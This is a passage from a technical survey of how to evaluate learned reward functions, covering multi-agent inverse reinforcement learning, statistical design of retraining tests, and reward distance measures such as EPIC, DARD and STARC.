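The other two structured priors also gave C between 49% and 50%, so knowing how the rewards relate to each other helped more than a good guess at their values.

The weakest prior has a normalised score of about −0.84 in the first column. One plausible explanation is that its reward still depends mainly on possession. The ball goes to a random player after a goal, so C would get more reward by keeping it than by scoring.

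The row for the best guess without structure shows why testing under one changed condition isn't enough. If the researchers had tested only the version in which the ball never changes hands, this guess would have looked as good as the true reward.

Because C's policies were computed rather than trained, poor training can't explain the losses. But the wins are harder to interpret. C's opponent was an equilibrium player, which doesn't try to exploit mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every game to someone who always chooses paper. A policy that scores 50% against equilibrium play may likewise lose to an opponent that exploits its mistakes. With C's policy frozen, the soccer game becomes an ordinary decision process with 800 states, so the best response to C would be easy to find.

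In a companion study, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) had agents trained on the multi-agent method's rewards play directly against agents trained on a single-agent method's rewards, without such reference players. The single-agent method treats the opponent's policy as a fixed part of the environment. The agents trained on the multi-agent rewards won every decided game with two of the three priors, and between 62% and 77% of decided games with the third.

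A 100% win rate could mean only that the loser was very weak. In the first study, multi-agent rewards learned with the same priors roughly tied with the true reward, so the single-agent rewards seem to be far worse than the true reward, not just slightly worse than a rival.

### Regret, and a change of players

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure regret, which is close to exploitability. For a set of policies, one per player, regret is the most any player could gain on the true reward by changing only its own policy. Zero regret means the policies form an equilibrium. They estimate regret by training each policy further on the true reward.

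They applied this to Keep-Away, in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to push the first player away. Random policies had a regret of 41.3, and the demonstrators had a regret of 0.011. Their method, IESAR, learns each player's reward separately while the others keep to their demonstrated policies. It produced policies with a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.032 for copying the demonstrators' actions.

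Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues treat these results as roughly equal, but acknowledge that the estimate depends on the optimiser. The low regret may be inaccurate, because the first player's return was −6.50 with IESAR and −3.84 for the demonstrators. It could still be accurate if the other player blocked better, but the extra training may instead have got stuck and missed a better policy.

Low regret is also weak evidence that a learned reward will work when the other player changes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a crossing. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the other loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. From demonstrations in which the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight, IESAR learned rewards under which the first prefers swerving and the second prefers going straight, whatever the other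 does. These rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly, but a new agent given the second driver's reward will go straight even against someone who always goes straight, and they will crash.

To rule out such failures, the paper defines player-agnostic rationality. A learned reward has this property if, against every possible set of opponents, its best achievable return is within ε of the true reward's. Doubling a reward can violate the definition as written without changing any agent's behaviour, a problem that a retraining test avoids.

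Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. They learned the first bidder's reward, lowered the item's average value to the other three, and computed a new equilibrium. The table shows the first bidder's true payoff and its standard deviation across runs (the paper mentions both 5 and 10 runs).

| Basis of the first bidder's strategy | Original opponents | New opponents |
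|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 0.257 ± 0.005 | 0.464 ± 0.006 |
| Learned value of the item | 0.252 ± 0.010 | 0.458 ± 0.003 |
| Learned neural network reward | 0.223 ± 0.026 | 0.366 ± 0.050 |
| Old strategy, unchanged | 0.208 ± 0.055 | 0.386 ± 0.117 |

Against the original opponents, agents trained on the neural network reward did 87% as well as agents trained on the true payoff. Against new opponents, they did 79% as well, which was no better than keeping the old strategy, and that needs no reward. The version that learned only the item's value to the bidder lost almost nothing. It had the auction's rules built in, so that value was the only number left to learn. Many tasks can't be reduced to one unknown number in this way.

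### Why watching one match may not be enough

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count the equations that one equilibrium gives for a game's payoffs. They assume that both players choose better actions more often but not always, and that the payoffs depend on d unknown numbers. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the observed probabilities of those actions give m + n − 2 equations. The payoffs can be recovered exactly only if d of these equations are independent. When each player has three actions, there are nine payoffs but only four equations, so one equilibrium can't determine the payoffs without further knowledge about them.

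This ambiguity can be harmful because some of the remaining rewards can lead to worse decisions than others, as Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. In their setting, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower with an unknown reward responds to it. The leader wants to learn enough about that reward to choose a good policy. The leader's sub-optimality is how much less it earns with the policy it chooses than with the best one.

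A version of their example uses coins. The leader and the follower each show heads or tails. One kind of follower gets 0.75 if the coins match and 0.25 if they don't, and the other kind gets the reverse. If the leader always tosses a fair coin, both kinds of follower expect 0.5 from either choice, so both show heads half the time, and no number of observations would reveal which kind the follower is.

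Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower shows heads. The leader should always show heads to a follower that likes matching and always show tails to one that doesn't. Suppose also that the follower picks each option with probability proportional to exp(η × expected reward), with η = 4, so it favours better options fairly strongly. The leader's right choice then produces heads 88% of the time, and the wrong one 12%. The proof constructs such a pair of followers for any fixed leader policy, not just a fair coin.

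A retraining test can fail on the same example. Suppose the true reward is for matching and the learned reward is for not matching. The opponent in the demonstrations is a fair coin, and an agent earns 0.5 on the true reward against it whatever it does, so testing against that opponent alone would miss the error. If the opponent always shows heads, an agent trained on the learned reward earns 0.25 on the true reward, and one trained on the true reward earns 0.75.

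### Choosing opponents that reveal the reward

A few rounds of always showing heads would separate the two kinds of follower. Bergerault and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. After a warm-up, the leader repeatedly estimates the follower's reward from all the responses so far, then picks the policy for which the follower's response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

They prove that the leader's expected sub-optimality shrinks at least as fast as √(d/K), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of unknowns in the reward and K is the number of interactions after the warm-up. Quadrupling K therefore halves the bound. They also construct a game in which no method can improve on this rate. In that game, the follower responds slightly more to one of the leader's d actions, and the leader has to find out which.

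The guarantee holds only if the game has one stage, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the warm-up is long enough. The required length grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and the follower's consistency. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up, but without the guarantee.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of rangers and poachers, with 50 random seeds. It matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from a known equilibrium. One of those fixed-equilibrium methods came closest, so a fixed opponent can be more informative than the fair coin.

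So when collecting demonstrations, it is better to record an expert against several quite different opponents than in more games against the same one. Researchers who can't arrange the games can at least select records with varied opponents. All researchers should also leave some opponents out of the demonstrations and save them for the retraining test. Ideally, these opponents would make the agent choose between actions that the demonstrations left nearly equal, as the player who always shows heads does.

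### A floor and a ceiling

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, also study what an observer can learn by choosing opponents. They ask language models to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. The models can also write opponents to probe the programs. Probing improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but it mainly helped the stronger models. Some of the weaker models wrote opponents that stood still.

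The benchmark recovers policies, not rewards, so its results are not direct evidence about learned rewards. A copy of a fixed policy also can't show what the original player would do under new rules. But the researchers' method of scoring usefulness would suit a reward test well. A language model writes a program to beat the hidden player, given only the rules of the game (blind), the reconstructed program, or the hidden player's real code (oracle). For all five models tested, the average win rate was lowest in the blind condition and highest with the real code.

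A reward test could measure how much a learned reward helps an agent prepare for an opponent whose aims it doesn't know. The agent would prepare with no information about the opponent's reward, with the learned reward, and with the true one. If it wins 40% of games with no information, 55% with the learned reward and 60% with the true one, the learned reward has provided three quarters of the improvement that the true reward provides.

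The scale works only with a clear gap between floor and ceiling. Rahmani and colleagues found that models that already won often when blind gained the least from extra information. With such a model, even a perfect reconstruction would look almost useless, so the hidden player should be hard to beat without knowing anything about it.

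## How many rewards, agents and games a verdict needs

The result of a retraining test depends on chance in three ways. Learning the reward again gives a different network, training another agent on the same frozen reward gives a different policy, and the same policy wins some hands and loses others. If one agent trained on one learned reward played every hand, a win of 96 mbb/h can have a small error bar and still be luck, because playing more hands averages out only the third kind of chance.

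### The nested formula

These sources are nested, because each reward has its own agents and each agent plays its own hands. The variance of the average result is

Var(mean) = Vr/R + Va/(R·A) + Vg/(R·A·G)

R is the number of separately learned rewards, A the number of agents trained on each reward, and G the number of games each agent plays. Vr is the variance between rewards, Va the variance between agents trained on the same reward, and Vg the variance between games played by the same agent. The standard error is the square root of the total. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses the same formula for training seeds, environments and trajectories.

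Suppose the standard deviation is 100 mbb/h between rewards, 80 between agents and 5,000 between hands. One reward, one agent and a million hands give a variance of 10,000 + 6,400 + 25, so the standard error is about 128 mbb/h. Playing nine million more hands would lower it by less than 0.1. If ten rewards with five agents each share the same million hands, the variance is 1,000 + 128 + 25 and the standard error is about 34. A researcher who treated all the hands as independent would report a standard error of about 5 in both cases.

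The right standard error also depends on the claim. For a claim about one finished reward, it leaves out Vr, because that reward will not be learned again. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for methods that improve an AI agent's prompts. Evaluation noise limits a claim about one finished prompt, while a claim about the method must also account for differences between runs.

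| Design, with a million hands in total | Standard error for the method | Standard error for one of its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reward, 1 agent | 128 | 80 |
| 1 reward, 50 agents | 101 | 12 |
| 10 rewards, 5 agents each | 34 | 39 |
| 50 rewards, 1 agent each | 19 | 87 |

The table assumes a fixed opponent. In a head-to-head test, the opponent is an agent trained on the standard reward, and retraining it would produce a different player. If retraining typically changes the result by 80 mbb/h, and all fifty agents in the ten-by-five design play the same opponent, the standard error rises from 34 to about 87. The test therefore needs several agents trained on the standard reward too.

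### Choosing the numbers

If learning a reward cost nothing, the best way to judge a method would be to train one agent on each of many rewards. When it does cost something, the most efficient number of agents per reward is roughly

A = √(Va/Vr × Cr/Ca)

where Cr is the cost of learning a reward and Ca the cost of training an agent. In the example, if a reward costs as much as four agents, A is 1.6. Five agents per reward would be the best choice only if a reward cost as much as 39 agents. Researchers still need at least two agents on some of the rewards, or they can't tell Va from Vr.

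To have an 80% chance of detecting a true margin δ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 7.85 × V/δ² rewards, where V is the variance of one reward's average result. In the example, V is 11,530 with five agents per reward and 20,000 hands per agent, so the team needs 10 rewards to detect a margin of 100 mbb/h and 37 to detect 50 mbb/h.

These spreads are invented, and real ones have to come from a pilot. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how to run one. It trained two kinds of agent in a small grid world with 30 seeds each, then replayed every finished agent three more times to separate differences between seeds from noise in the evaluation. Detecting a 10-point gap in success rate would take 11 seeds, and detecting a 5-point gap would take 43. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 seeds to 36, because most of the variation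 is between seeds.

Judging whether each agent had learned the task, yes or no, was far noisier than measuring average returns. Replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs of one kind, and detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that pass would take 93 seeds. Retraining tests should therefore compare average returns rather than count how many agents pass.

Few papers run this many repetitions. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents, in which the new method beat its closest rival by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one run. On their noisiest benchmark, comparing four methods with one run each would identify the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

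Repeating reward learning with only a new random seed may miss the main source of variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models on three separate batches of data with eight seeds each, and the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the choice of data and from unexplained differences between runs. Three batches give only a rough estimate, but the concern applies to reward learning. Ten rewards fitted to the same demonstrations can't show how much the result depends on those demonstrations, so each run should use its own sample of them if there are enough.

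There is good evidence that Vr isn't zero. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models for language models performed almost equally well on familiar data, but pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

### Intervals from a handful of runs

The simplest sound method is to average all the results for each reward, then treat each average as one observation. The spread of these averages already includes the noise from agents and games. The 95% interval is their mean plus or minus t × s/√R, where s is the standard deviation of the R averages and t is a multiplier that is larger for smaller R. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives t as 4.303 for three observations and 2.262 for ten.

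Suppose three rewards average +150, +90 and +30 mbb/h. Their mean is +90 and the interval runs from −59 to +239, so even the sign is uncertain. Ten rewards with the same mean and spread would give an interval from +47 to +133.

This calculation assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. A bootstrap avoids that assumption by resampling the observed results many times with replacement and measuring how much the mean varies. It has to draw rewards first, then agents within each reward, then games within each agent. Drawing from a single pool of all the games would make the reward term far too small.

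Resampling the training seeds can change the verdict, as one comparison on household data in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) shows. The effect was +0.0037. Averaging over five training seeds before resampling gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, and the researchers reported no effect.

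A bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained algorithms 100 times or more on 26 Atari games and checked how often bootstrap confidence intervals from smaller samples contained the true value. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. With ten, they were good, but they pooled 260 results across the 26 games, and the method is less useful for a single task.

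Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. One extreme score can't dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. It suits a large set of games that includes both trivial and nearly impossible ones.

It is a poor choice as the only summary of a retraining test, because the runs it drops may be the failures the test is meant to find. Patterson and colleagues found rare but disastrous runs of DQN, the algorithm used in the poker experiment, in nearly every environment they tried. On one simple navigation task, about 5% of runs failed. At that rate, a sample of ten runs contains no failure about 60% of the time, in which case its interval is too high and too narrow. The team needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the mean accurately.

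Someone who plans to train a single new agent on a reward cares less about the average than about how badly that agent might do. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for this, which estimate the range that contains the results of, say, 90% of all agents. A one-sided interval can be computed from 29 agents trained on the reward. The chance that all 29 avoid the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so one can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future agents will do no worse than the worst of the 29.

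A performance profile takes less effort to add. It plots the share of runs that exceed each score, so a reader can see whether most rewards are mediocre, or half are excellent and half are useless.

### Pairing runs and replaying deals

Subtracting one result from another cancels the random variation they share. If each result has variance V and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2V(1 − ρ).

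In poker, the shared luck comes from the cards, so replaying each deal with the seats swapped cancels much of it. The analysis should count the two hands as one observation because they use the same deal.

Researchers can also pair training runs, for example by using the same initial weights and starting states for the agent trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the standard reward. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. If one seed controls both and one agent has a larger network, creating that network uses more random numbers, so the two agents start in different states.

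How much pairing seeds helps is uncertain, because small differences early in training can lead two agents to learn different behavior. Reveron-Fonseca trained both kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds, but his results imply that the gap between them varied by about 12 points from seed to seed, roughly as much as it would for unrelated runs. Pairing requires no extra runs, but it can't be relied on to replace them.

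### AIVAT

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) goes further by subtracting identifiable luck from the result of each poker hand. The method needs a value function, which estimates how much each situation is worth to a player. Suppose it rates a player's cards at +3 big blinds, while the average over all possible deals is 0. AIVAT then subtracts 3 big blinds from that hand's result. These corrections average zero over many deals, even if the value function is bad, so they don't bias the estimated win rate. But a bad value function removes less noise and can even add some.

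AIVAT makes the same correction for random actions by any player whose action probabilities are known. It also averages over the other cards that player could have held. Researchers who trained the agents have these probabilities. Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to reduce the standard deviation by 68% in no-limit hold'em, so a tenth of the hands gives the same precision. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a newer implementation made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 without it.

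AIVAT's variance reduction matters when hands are hard to collect. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against human professionals, and its raw result was a loss of 70 mbb/h with a standard error of 88. AIVAT's estimate from the same hands was a win of 48 mbb/h with a standard error of 25. In a retraining test, AIVAT reduces only Vg, so with one reward, one agent and a million hands, the standard error would fall only from 128.2 to 128.1 mbb/h. AIVAT is more useful for judging single agents in the ten-by-five design, where each agent plays only 20,000 hands and its standard error would fall from about 35 mbb/h to 11.

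The value function must be fixed before anyone sees the match data. Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They fitted the value function to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating, and could then "prove" that every player had won and also that every player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

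### Several comparisons at once

A team that tests five useless rewards at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false success, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five rewards is tested at 1%. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against false successes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, where m is the number of tests, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first counts as a success under Bonferroni, but all three do under Holm.

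The count of comparisons should include every checkpoint, opponent and setting that the researchers could have reported as their main result. Adding runs until the interval excludes zero also makes a false positive more likely, so they should fix the number of runs in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to avoid significance tests, because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough data, and a million hands can easily be enough. A confidence interval also shows how large the difference is.

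### What ten rewards with five agents each can show

McKinney and colleagues used a ten-by-five design in HalfCheetah, which supports a claim about the method, at least for that task and learning algorithm. Each run collected its own comparisons, so the spread between rewards includes the effect of chance differences in the data.

But agents trained on the same reward have correlated results. With the spreads in the poker example, the correlation is 0.61. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) explains the standard correction, the design effect. With A agents per reward and a correlation of ρ, treating the agents as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (A − 1)ρ, which is 3.4 here. The fifty agents are then worth about 15 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the grouping is only about half as wide as it should be. McKinney and colleagues plot 90% confidence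 bands but don't explain whether these allow for the grouping.

Ten rewards are also too few to measure the spread well. If the observed standard deviation between rewards is 100, the true one could plausibly be from about 70 to 180. And if one reward in twenty fails badly, a sample of ten will probably include no such failure.

### Reading a p-value from a million tournaments

Silue and colleagues report p < 10⁻¹⁰ for the H-AIRL poker match, based on a million tournaments over 20 seeds, but they don't report how many rewards or agents were used. If a seed changed only the cards, the p-value applies only to the two agents that played. If each seed trained new agents on one frozen reward, it applies to that reward. It applies to H-AIRL as a method only if each seed began by learning a new reward.

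The standard errors don't show which it was. A player can lose only about 25 big blinds in a hand of limit hold'em, so if each tournament was one independent hand, luck in the cards could produce a standard error of at most 25 mbb/h. AIRL's standard error is 34, so it may have been calculated from the averages of the 20 seeds. But a t-test on 20 averages would give +96 ± 14 a p-value of about two in a million, which is strong evidence but far above 10⁻¹⁰.

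Silue and colleagues also lowered their significance threshold to 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20) to allow for correlation between seeds. This is a Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for running many tests, but they ran only two. If the seeds are correlated, the standard error is too small, and the analysis has to group the correlated results.

With the spreads in the example, if one agent trained on one reward plays all the hands, a method with no real advantage would score +96 or better about 23% of the time. AIRL's −693 is harder to explain by ordinary variation, because it would be more than five standard errors below zero, but one disastrous training run could produce it.

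Before readers can interpret such a p-value, a paper has to disclose:

- how many rewards the researchers learned, how many agents they trained on each, and how many on the standard reward
- what changed from one seed to the next
- whether the agents swapped seats and replayed deals
- which test produced the p-value, and what it counted as one observation
- the result for every seed

### When retraining is too expensive to repeat

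If a team can train only five new agents, the best way to assign them depends on whether it wants to evaluate one learned reward or the method that produced it. In the example, training all five on one reward gives a standard error of about 36 for that reward, which is the relevant figure if a laboratory will reuse that exact network. For a claim about the method, the standard error is 106 if the five agents share a reward and 57 if each trains on a different one.

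Researchers can do some of the missing repetition in small environments. Where they can compute the best policy for a frozen reward, as McKinney and colleagues nearly did in their two-room grid, they don't need to train agents, and Va disappears. They can then test dozens of rewards. The spread in results across those rewards may not carry over to a larger task, but it is a better starting guess than zero. Old training runs on the standard reward also give a rough idea of how much agents differ in the large task.

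A single failed run can prove that the learned reward is faulty, if cross-scoring shows that the reward ranks the failed agent above a good one. A single success is much weaker evidence, because it can't show how often other agents trained on the same reward would fail. A team with one successful run should call it a demonstration, publish the full learning curve, and leave out any error bar based only on games.

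## Cheaper checks that need no new agent

A thorough retraining test can take fifty new agents, and the result still depends on the learning algorithm, the settings and luck. It also needs a true reward, or somebody to judge what the agents do. Researchers can avoid much of this work if they can spot a bad reward with a static score, a measure computed on fixed data without training an agent.

### Removing shaping and scale

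In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues propose a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step converts each reward to a canonical form without shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of state s, over random actions and random next states, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. Suppose shaping lowers the reward for every step out of s by 5. Then m(s) falls by 5 too, apart from a constant that the last term removes, so subtracting m(s) undoes the change. Adding γm(s′) likewise cancels the part of the shaping that depends on the next state.

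The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a collection of steps, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, suppose a robot earns 8 for each trip carrying parcels from a depot to a shop and 0 for any other step, and γ is 0.5. We can make a disguised copy of this reward by doubling every reward and adding shaping with a potential of 0 at the depot and −16 at the shop.

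| Step | Original | Copy | Original, canonical | Copy, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Depot to shop | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | 8 | −1 | −2 |

In the original, m is 4 at the depot and 0 at the shop, so m̄ is 2. The canonical reward for a delivery is therefore 8 + 0 − 4 − 1 = 3. The raw rewards in the first two columns have exactly zero correlation, and the copy gives its highest reward for driving back empty. But the copy's canonical rewards are exactly twice the original's, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. Both rewards train the robot to shuttle back and forth.

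Because the distance ignores shaping, it is also 0 between a reward given only at the goal and a shaped version that guides the agent there, although a new agent may be able to learn from only one of them.

### The case against judging by trained policies

Gleave and colleagues object that a retraining test can reject a good reward function because the new agent was trained poorly, or accept a bad one. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B, a new agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A is unreachable. Cross-scoring and transfer tests catch many of these mistakes, but they require even more training.

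To test whether EPIC predicts the results of retraining, the team used the maze in which Fu and colleagues had moved a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using only steps from the original maze, then trained new agents in both mazes with nine seeds. The mixed data in the table combine random actions with an expert's actions.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, mixed data | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
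|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates the two useful learned rewards from the two useless ones, even for the maze with the moved wall. The problem was not visible in the returns of the co-trained AIRL agents, which were −5.4 and −5.1. But this comparison covers only four rewards, and the useful ones are very far apart from the useless ones in distance, so it provides little evidence about finer distinctions. The reward fitted to preferences was further from the true reward than the one fitted to labels, yet agents trained on it did better in the changed maze.

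A growing distance doesn't always mean worse agents either, as McKinney and colleagues found when they used EPIC in their plain grid.

### Errors that the data rarely cover

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so with random data Mirage looks better than either useful learned reward. The mixed data include trips around the wall, so they reveal this flaw.

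The team's bound on regret depends on coverage in the same way. For an environment with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and D is the EPIC distance. K describes how badly the data underrepresent the steps that matter: an optimal policy for either reward may take any given step at most K times as often as it appears in the data. The bound holds even under new dynamics, as long as K is large enough for them. In practice it is very loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 100. Regret can't exceed 200, but the bound is 160,000 × D, so it tells researchers something only if D is below 0.00125. The best learned reward in the maze had a distance about 20 times as large.

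Any average error on a fixed dataset can be low even when the learned reward would lead a new agent astray. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only show how accurate a reward is on the kind of data it contains, and that optimising the reward moves the agent away from those data. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except in one state, where it is 10 too high, and that state makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. The average error is only 0.001. If true rewards never exceed 1, a new agent will head for that state and stay there if it can. Making the state rarer in the data lowers the measured error without changing what the agent does, so no average error above zero is low enough to be safe for every dataset.

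A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible step. If each step makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/p. The best policy for the learned reward then has a regret of at most 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). But if p is 0.0001 and γ is 0.99, keeping this bound below 1 requires an average error below one two-millionth. A continuous task has infinitely many possible steps, so p is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

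### DARD and impossible steps

Because EPIC's averages pair every state with every other, they include impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across the room. A learned network was never trained on such steps, so its output for them is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose next states that the agent could reach. The last term of their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), still includes a few impossible steps, but they are far less extreme than EPIC's.

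One test of EPIC and DARD used a simulated arm that reaches for a target. A reward fitted to labels trained agents to an average return of 82.3, about the same as the true reward's 82.4, while a reward fitted to preferences led to only 32.8. With data from random actions, EPIC put the preference-fitted reward closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the label-fitted one). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-fitted reward and 0.050 for the label-fitted one, but the gap was too small to show how much worse the preference-fitted reward was for training.

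In a second task, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. One reward trained better agents than the true reward did, but EPIC gave it a distance of 0.69, which rated it as almost unrelated to the task. DARD gave the same reward a distance of 0.03.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, so it can't support a claim that a reward function will transfer to different ones. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that it does badly when every step available from a state has almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny increments towards a goal. The differences between steps are then so small that noise in the network obscures them.

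### What STARC guarantees

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with stronger guarantees about regret. Its canonical form removes shaping and ignores how a reward is divided among chance outcomes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 are worth the same as 5 and 5. STARC then rescales both rewards and measures the distance d between them.

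Suppose the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from policy 1 to policy 2 loses at most U × d × (best true return − worst true return), where d is the distance between the learned and true rewards and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that, for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least the same expression with a smaller constant L in place of U. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

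EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, which can be misleading. If rewards are in the thousands but the best and worst policies differ by just over 1 point, a loss of 1 point is tiny relative to the rewards but is nearly the whole difference between those policies. Wulfe and colleagues gave no bound for DARD.

The lower bound applies to some pair of policies, which may not include the one a new agent learns. The reward that ranks C above B can have a large STARC distance and still train an agent that goes straight to A. A large distance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that retraining would fail.

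Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. These results depended heavily on the details of the calculation. The correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.05 with another way of measuring size and distance. On the simulated arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose exact distance is 0, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for a reversed reward, whose exact distance is 2. The estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

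The most practical version of STARC has to estimate the future reward of a fixed policy, such as a random one. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that this can take about as much work as training a policy, which would remove the advantage over training a new agent. The objection is strongest in large environments, though following a fixed policy at least doesn't require exploring for a better one.

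SRRD is a distance for cases where researchers know the rewards only for recorded steps. In a 10-by-10 grid, EPIC averages over at least 10,000 steps, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In an example with eight states, EPIC's canonical form removed all the shaping when every step was present, but left random variation with a standard deviation of 7.4 when 77% of the steps were missing.

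### Common measures in robotics

Robotics researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as path length and jerkiness, and learn only the weights. They report alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Another common measure is relative reward, which is the true reward of the path planned with the learned weights, divided by the highest possible true reward.

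*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how both can mislead. In its example, a user cares equally about path length and jerkiness, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates, 0.4 and 0.6 and the reverse, each have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 points of true reward and the second loses 0.52. With a different destination, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Alignment is therefore no help in choosing between the estimates, and the one that does better on one route does worse on the other.

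They prove that the loss of reward has no upper limit unless the alignment is perfect, however close to 1 it is. Relative reward can also be high in one setting and near zero in another. This happens because plans can change abruptly, as when a slightly higher weight on path length sends a robot around the other side of an obstacle.

These worst cases might be rare, so the researchers also drew random weights for three robot tasks. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between relative rewards in different settings was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Learned weights might behave differently. But a planner computed all the paths, so bad training can't explain the weak correlations, and they are a good reason to test a reward in several settings.

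### Human rankings in place of a true reward

The distances above all need the true reward or a trusted substitute. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses a person's ranking of trajectories instead. Its trajectory alignment coefficient is Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, between that ranking and the one the reward function produces.

In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, while most people would rank them the other way. The other five of the six comparisons match people's preferences, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The trajectories must have the same starting conditions, because otherwise shaping could change the ranking.

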